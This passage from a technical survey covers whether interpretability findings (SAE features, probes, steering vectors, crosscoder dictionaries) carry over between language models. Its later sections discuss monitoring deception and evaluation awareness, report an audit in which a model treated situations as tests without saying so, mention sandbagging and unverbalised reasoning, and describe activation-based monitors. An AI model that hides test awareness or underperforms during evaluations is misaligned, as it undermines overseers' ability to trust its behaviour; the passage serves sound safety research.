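Two features can match well even if their correlation is moderate. For example, if two features are active only on the same two tokens out of a million, one with values of 4 and 1 and the other with values of 1 and 4, their correlation is only about 0.47. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is common for complex features, which can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. So the method probably understates how many complex features the two models share.

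They also compared how a transformer and Mamba implement an induction circuit, which predicts "Lovelace" when the model reads "Ada" in a text where "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared. In a transformer, one attention head passes information about each token to the token after it, and a later head uses this to find what followed "Ada" last time. Mamba does something similar without attention heads. A component that mixes neighbouring tokens combines "Ada" with "Lovelace", and the state in layer 17 stores the result until the model needs it. Mamba writes this information into the state one token later than it has to, and the team doesn't know why. A researcher who knew the transformer circuit would therefore know which steps to look for in Mamba but would still have to find the components that perform them.

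### Models of different sizes

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a weaker form of the hypothesis. Two SAEs may learn different features, but the features they have in common might still be arranged in similar ways. The team first paired features by the correlation of their activity. They removed features for punctuation, spaces and the like, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs that used the same feature twice. Usually about 20% of the pairs were left. They then compared the decoder directions of these pairs using two scores:

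- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions in each set of vectors and measures how well a linear transformation can line them up.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features in each model and measures how well the two lists agree on their order.

The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose four features lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in one model, and at the same points with the first coordinate tripled in the other. A linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other, so SVCCA gives a perfect score of 1. In the first model, both pairs of opposite points are further apart than any neighbours, but in the second, one opposite pair is the furthest apart and the other is the closest together, so the rank correlation between the two lists of distances is 0.

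The real results show the same pattern, but less strongly. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA only 0.195. Pairing the features at random gave 0.009 and 0.0004, so both results are far above chance. This suggests that a linear transformation can map many features from one model to the other, but the distances between features match much less closely.

Groups of related features were also similar across models, though not always. Between Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 features about emotions, 0.72 for features about countries, and 0.65 for 126 features about the calendar. Between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the country features scored only 0.39, which wasn't significantly better than random pairing.

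These scores describe only a selected fifth of the features. The features were selected by their activity and scored by their directions, so the result isn't circular, but it doesn't show how similar the other four fifths are. In one comparison of two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, only 7% of the pairs passed the selection, and the SVCCA score was 0.3. Lan and colleagues call the shared features "weakly universal".

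*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found similar results, with a peak SVCCA of 0.73 and a peak RSA of 0.22. In both studies the middle layers were the most alike. Son and colleagues also combined groups of features. "Nature" with "people" scored 0.63, but "country" with "people" scored 0.03, worse than random pairing. They suggest that the models seldom connect countries with people. But the first score came from layer 10 of both models and the second from layers 10 and 19, so the choice of layers may explain the difference.

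A more direct test is to fit a transformation from one model's activations to another's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) and used it to move SAE weights between models of different sizes. They concluded that small and large models have highly similar representation spaces. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, similarly moved steering vectors from small models to larger ones and found that the vectors could keep their effects.

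### One dictionary for several models

Matching features after training leaves each model with its own dictionary. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single list of feature values f(x) for two models, A and B, and rebuilds both activations from it:

x̂_A = W_A f(x) + b_A

x̂_B = W_B f(x) + b_B

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses a crosscoder, which gives every feature one direction in each of two models, and classifies the features by the lengths of these directions. A feature is shared if its two directions have similar lengths, and it matters only to model A if its direction in model B has a length close to zero.

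A crosscoder can make two models look more alike than they are. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias towards shared features, which probably arises because a shared feature lowers the error for both models but takes up only one place in the dictionary. One remedy is to reserve 10% of the dictionary for features that must be shared. These features absorb the most obvious common patterns, which leaves more room for features that only one model has.

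*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the idea to three vision models. At each training step, the encoder for one randomly chosen model produces feature values, and each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from those values. For the three models, 38%, 26% and 23% of the shared dictionary's directions had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in an SAE trained on that model alone. These rates are better than chance, but most of the shared dictionary's directions had no such counterpart. Some of the mismatch would probably appear without any sharing, since two SAEs trained separately on the same model also learn somewhat different directions.

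*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) built a shared dictionary for four language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with about a billion parameters. The models cut text into tokens differently, so the team lined up the places where all four had read exactly the same text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each feature should represent the same thing in all four models. Half of the training steps combine the feature values from the four models and keep the 128 features with the highest totals. The other half use the values from one random model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

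The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. When each model's encoder worked alone, an average of 59 of the 128 features were the same in all four models. A typical feature's values had a correlation of nearly 0.8 between models, 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs matched afterwards.

Training rewards the dictionary for this kind of agreement, so we can't tell from the figures how alike the models would look without that reward. The team therefore froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and a decoder for each. One was Qwen3.5 2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three quarters of its blocks. The frozen dictionary explained 97% as much variance as an SAE made for that model. This is stronger evidence because the features were fixed before the new model was attached, but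 the new encoder still learned to select the features that the original models selected. Attaching a network with random weights would show how much of this success requires a trained model.

The shared features were more alike across models in what they detect than in how they affect the output. Scores for how clearly a label described a feature correlated at about 0.9 between models, while scores for the feature's effect on the output correlated at only 0.48. Features that detected particular tokens never worked for steering. Only 10.6% of the cases tested had clear labels, though separate SAEs did no better, at 4% to 10%. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only partial agreement in function.

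*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes earlier shared dictionaries because they align concepts only by index number, while each model keeps its own version of each concept. A common index may be enough for reusing labels, but it isn't enough for predicting what happens when a feature changes.

### The dispute over converging representations

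In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a common model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, later models should resemble each other more than today's do.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model, and for its caption, the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, and it was higher for better language models.

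Other studies of convergence use scores that depend on all the distances at once. A popular one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes a table of the similarities between all pairs of inputs for each model and measures how well the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways in which larger models can get higher scores by chance. The first is their width, the number of dimensions in an activation. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so in both tables every input resembles only itself, and the tables look alike. For n inputs and two unrelated sets of random vectors with d dimensions, CKA comes to roughly:

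d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.2 for 256 dimensions, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which reduces the problem. The nearest-neighbour score hardly has this problem, because with ten neighbours among 1,023 other inputs, chance agreement is about 1% at any width.

The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score.

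Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calibration:

1. Shuffle which caption belongs to which picture, using the same order in every layer.
2. Repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers.
3. Do this many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

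s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large model scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

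Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with larger collections. A vision model and a language model agreed on 13.5% of the ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 pictures, but on only 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other cars, whereas in a large one the vision model can find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make. When the researchers let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable. So the models agree on broad categories but arrange the items inside them differently. The rise in agreement with better language models also levelled off for more recent ones.

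*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. The researchers connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counted the links that two models shared. This score, which they regard as a measure of global structure, kept rising with model ability after calibration. It rose much less when the links also had to have similar lengths.

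Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the score mostly repeats the local test. They also question the calibration of CKA, because the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the most real agreement. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. With fixed layers and the original data preparation, the trend kept its direction. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems right. The claim that these models share broad neighbourhoods has better support.

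Even that wouldn't guarantee shared features. Two models can place the same inputs close together and still need different dictionaries to describe them.

### Shared text or shared architecture

Two language models can resemble each other because they have similar architectures or because they were trained on similar text. To separate these causes, researchers could train a transformer and a Mamba model on each of two collections of text. If features come mainly from the text, a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same collection should have more similar features than two transformers trained on different collections.

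Wang and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the architecture, which made very little difference. This result fits the evidence that co-occurrence counts produce the circle of months in both word vectors and Gemma, but it doesn't show how much difference changing the text would make. Peng and colleagues did vary the text, but only the text used to train the dictionaries, not the models.

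*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* compares models trained on different text, each in a single language. Their representations were partly compatible, and more so when the models had more training data or the languages were closely related. The researchers also copied activations from one model into another without fitting a transformation. This shifted the second model's predictions towards related meanings, most strongly in the early and middle layers. So two models don't need to be trained on the same sentences to share concepts, but the text does affect how much they share. Texts in different languages still describe much the same world, so changing the language changes the training data less than it may seem.

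A vision model and a language model differ more than two models of the same kind do, both in their training data and in how they work. Koepke and colleagues found that as the collection grew, agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable, while agreement between vision and language models collapsed. This suggests that the fine detail of what models learn depends on the kind of data, although more similar designs may also help explain why two vision models agree more than a vision model and a language model.

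The feature comparisons in this section cover language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have. A few of these models were trained to follow instructions, but none were trained mainly to reason. The results may not extend to reasoning models, because the simplest features matched best, and a feature for a step in a long argument is more like the complex features that matched less well.

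## Which interpretability findings carry over to a new model

A researcher who knows one language model well may have to start again when the next one comes out. How much of the old work is still useful depends on the kind of finding:

| Kind of finding | Example | Test on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled features | A dictionary with labels such as "Arabic script" | Apply the old dictionary to the new activations and measure how well it reconstructs them |
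| A broad distinction | The model represents positive and negative reviews differently | Move a probe from the old model and measure its accuracy |
| A geometric relation | The months form a circle | Check the order of the months, or fit a map on some concepts and test it on others |
| A causal claim | Removing a feature makes the model worse at Arabic | Make the matching change in the new model and compare the effects |
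| A method or metric | Training an SAE produces features that people can label | Repeat the procedure, including its controls |

### Labelled features

An old dictionary is most likely to work on a new model that is a fine-tuned version of the old one. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tests this on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. The researchers trained one SAE on the base model and another, with identical settings, on the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They inserted each SAE into the fine-tuned model and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The old SAE was a good substitute for the new one at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but not at layer 27, the deepest. Instruction tuning probably changes the last layers most because they are closest to the output.

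Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the old labels still fit or that the dictionary covers everything. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to versions of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on four tasks. The SAEs stay fixed, so any change in feature values must come from the model. But they have no feature for a concept the model first learns during fine-tuning. That concept could appear only as a larger reconstruction error or as unexpected activity in features with other labels.

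Moving a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a model of another size is harder. Chen and colleagues learned an affine map in each direction between each pair of models. To use a small model's SAE on a larger model, they mapped the larger model's activation down, applied the SAE and mapped the result back up. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 21% to 42%. The small model's activations have fewer dimensions, so its SAE can detect and write features in only part of the larger model's space.

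The small model also computes less. When Chen and colleagues ran text through the early layers of the 2B model and finished in the later layers of the 9B model, the loss was 39% higher than for the 9B model alone. When they started in the 9B model and finished in the 2B model, the loss was only 8% higher than for the 2B model alone.

The old dictionary was still a useful starting point. In a pair of Pythia models, an SAE initialized with the transferred weights needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than one initialized with random weights.

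### Distinctions and geometric relations

A probe for a broad distinction is easier to move between models than a dictionary, because the probe needs only one direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The probes separated true from false answers to questions, and positive from negative reviews. The maps between the models came from 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts with no labels for either concept.

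Because a steering vector and a probe transform differently, researchers need a separate rule for moving each. Suppose model B's activation is (x + y, y) wherever model A's is (x, y). Adding (0, 1) in model A raises y by 1, and the matching change in model B is (1, 1). But a probe that reads y in model A, which is also stored as (0, 1), must stay (0, 1) in model B because y is still the second coordinate. If we moved the probe like a steering vector, we would get (1, 1), which reads x + 2y. In general, if M is the matrix of a map, a steering vector δ and a probe w move as follows:

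δ_B = M_(A→B) δ_A

w_B = M_(B→A)ᵀ w_A

The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.97 and guessing scores 0.5, a moved probe that keeps 85% of that difference scores 0.90. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the probes transferred, because the original probes were close to the maximum score. On a scale without a maximum, the moved probes kept 65% to 79%.

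Chen and colleagues had similar success within one model family. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on Pythia 160M as a probe trained on Pythia 160M itself.

Two models can share a distinction without applying it to the same cases. Sadeghi and Becker also trained probes to predict whether a model would produce a correct answer to a factual question in six attempts. When moved to another model, these probes kept 89% to 96% of their advantage. But the sets of questions the models couldn't answer overlapped only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher could therefore reuse the probe but would need a new list of difficult questions for the new model.

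Some geometric relations can be checked in a new model without a map from the old one. To check the circle of months, for example, a researcher can collect an activation for each month and see whether the twelve lie in calendar order. For larger sets of concepts, a researcher can fit a map between the two models on some of the concepts and test it on the rest. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a direction for each word, based on how small changes to an activation affect the output. The researchers fitted a rotation on some of the words that two models shared and tested it on others with different stems. They conclude that language and vision models approximately match after a rotation.

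That is a strong claim, because a rotation preserves distances. When Lan and colleagues compared two Gemma models, the distances between SAE features matched only weakly, so the geometry of words may carry over better than the geometry of SAE features.

### Causal claims

When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering vectors to another model, the steering vectors lost a larger share of their effectiveness in 11 of 12 comparisons. Each steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations for the two classes. With side effects on neutral text held constant, the moved vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors.

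The evidence for this difference is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers had decided in advance to count anything above 80% as strong sharing and anything below 50% as weak, and by those rules nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive. The maps may also have contributed to these results, since they explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment.

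Even within one model, a good probe may be a poor steering vector. Steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between averages, with the same side effects. So a probe that still works on a new model is weak evidence that the matching intervention will work there too.

Other studies also report partial success. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a linear map between the unembedding vectors of different Llama 3 models. With this map, steering vectors from the 1B and 3B models usually affected the 8B model much as they had the original models, on prompts that asked for a choice between two options. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Vectors that change the language of a response worked well for some languages and poorly for others, tending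 to do better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

Bello and colleagues add the map's constant shift to the steering vector, while Sadeghi and Becker leave it out, a difference that could affect the results. Leaving it out seems right, because a steering vector is the difference between two activations, and the shift cancels in the subtraction.

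A causal claim can also fail between two dictionaries for the same model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are vision encoders, networks that turn an image into vectors. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, and matched their features one to one by direction. The test removes a feature, separately removes its match, and compares the changes in the encoder's output, δ₁ and δ₂:

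error = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

Li counts the removal as carrying over if the error is at most 0.25. A match whose removal changes the output in the same direction but only half as much would just pass, since 0.5² = 0.25. The table shows the results for 2,560 pairs in each setting:

| Encoder and layer | Features in the SAE | Active features per token | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
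| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions, so the passes were not due to chance. The share of pairs that passed was lowest where the most features were active at once, and the share of stable features in Pythia 70M followed the same pattern. Dictionary size may matter too. In an earlier trial on layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with a dictionary of 6,144 features, compared with 70% with the smaller dictionary.

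Similar directions were necessary but not sufficient. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with similar encoder weights and similar decoder directions still failed. Two features can add the same direction to different parts of an image. To measure this, Li compared what the two features add at the layer where they operate:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the similarity of their activity across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. When c is 0.98 and r is 1, the layer error is 0.24 if ρ is 0.9 and 0.43 if ρ is 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.25, this formula wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for only 23 to 34 pairs in each setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the formula takes 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test.

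Studies that count a feature as stable when its direction reappears may therefore overestimate how many causal findings would survive retraining. Li did not test language models, so the size of the gap in them is unknown.

Claims about how features work together can also depend on the SAE's random seed. An attribution graph shows how much each feature influences other features and the output. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares these graphs between SAEs with different seeds. Matching features one to one reconstructed 22% of a graph, while writing each feature as a combination of several features from the other SAE reconstructed 57%.

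Researchers usually look only at features that pass some cut-off. The combinations reconstructed 85% of the features selected in one graph, but only 47% when the other graph was also limited to its own selected features. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from borderline features selected in only one graph. Combinations helped far less in Li's test, where they raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best setting.

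### Methods and metrics

A method can carry over even if none of its earlier results do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary text. One copy of the language model under study turns an activation into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction accurate.

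Anthropic researchers used this procedure on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the descriptions became more informative during training for all three. The procedure carried over, but each model needed its own trained copies. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be faithful, so researchers also have to check that for each model.

Metrics also need to be checked on a new model. Researchers may have to rescale a stability classifier's inputs, as Lim and colleagues did for GPT-2, and they should repeat the comparison with a random network before trusting a high interpretability score.

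### The argument from shared text

The main reason to expect findings to carry over is that models learn from similar text. The argument needs three premises:

1. The statistics of text determine much of the structure that a language model learns.
2. Later models will learn from similar text.
3. The finding concerns a part of the structure that those statistics determine.

The first premise has good support for common and simple concepts. Word counts predict the circle of months and the broad branches of a hierarchy, and replacing a transformer with Mamba barely changed the average match between features.

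The second is a forecast. It is plausible for the text that models learn from first, but companies also train models on example answers and with rewards for good outputs, and this later training could change much more from one generation to the next.

The third premise is weakest for the concepts that matter most for safety, such as deception or awareness of being tested, partly because these concepts may be rare in the training text. Steering vectors worked better for common languages than for rare ones, and Peng and colleagues' atomic-feature theory also implies that dictionaries recover common features first.

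Chen and colleagues provide more evidence by comparing features for sentence structure with features for meaning. They had a language model rewrite sentences so that only the structure stayed the same. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature that is active on the last comma in both sentences counts as structural, while one active only on the fruit counts as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use many of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. A feature for pretending to be less capable during a test would have such a specific meaning.

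These concepts also depend heavily on context. No particular word marks a situation as a test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Opus 4.6 before its release, their tool revealed cases where the model treated the situation as a test without saying so. They supported these findings with independent methods. Counts of neighbouring words are unlikely to predict where such a concept lies in the activations.

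Researchers can also easily test a simpler concept than the one they intended. Sadeghi and Becker's probe separates true answers from false ones, but a false answer may be an honest error, so their results don't show that a probe for deception would carry over.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds features

If later training only changes how a model uses its existing features, a dictionary for the base model should remain useful. Researchers can investigate this by training a crosscoder on several versions of a model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives each feature a score based on the lengths of its directions in the base model and the fine-tuned model:

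R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

R is 0.5 for a shared feature, close to 1 for one that belongs only to the base model, and close to 0 for one that fine-tuning added.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model at once: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and a version trained with reinforcement learning. In both Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning produced many features that were strongly specific to the fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer. It mostly preserved the shared features and changed how strongly the model used them.

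This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a dictionary, but the number of new features isn't a good measure of their importance. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) examines a version of Qwen2.5 3B trained with reinforcement learning to use software tools. The paper's crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for each version of the model. A single feature that belonged only to the trained version was enough to produce the full steering effect. A researcher who relied on the base model's dictionary could have missed it.

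The choice of crosscoder affects both results, because ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, while reserving space for exclusive features makes them easier to find. A model could reuse nearly all its features and still depend on one new feature for an important behaviour. None of these experiments involved deception or awareness of being tested, and the models had only 3 to 7 billion parameters.

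### Complete explanations or useful tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main goals include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

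The change came partly because a complete account has proved difficult, and partly because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found a similar shift between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

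Transfer matters less if a team can retrain a monitor for every model, because it doesn't need one set of features that holds for all of them. The training procedure still has to work on the next model, and the team needs a way to detect if it fails.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that influenced him.

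Larger dictionaries may still be worth building. If a model has a fixed set of basic features, as Peng and colleagues propose, a large enough dictionary could eventually include the rare ones that matter for safety. Anthropic also continues to work on SAEs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them a valuable tool and describe a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

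Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg, Nikhil Garg and two others argued in 2025 that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. This would explain why SAEs can be worth training even if they do worse than simpler methods at steering. To build a probe, researchers need labelled examples, so they must already suspect the concept exists. An SAE might reveal something nobody thought to look for, such as a feature that reinforcement learning has just added. To find such a feature, researchers would need to train a new SAE on the new model, because the old one doesn't include it.

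In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic about complete explanations but doubts that they require SAEs. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early vision model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. With a different architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were.

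If Cammarata is right, researchers could avoid the instability of dictionaries by studying neurons directly. They would probably still have to label each new model's neurons, because Wang and colleagues found almost no matching neurons in Pythia and Mamba.
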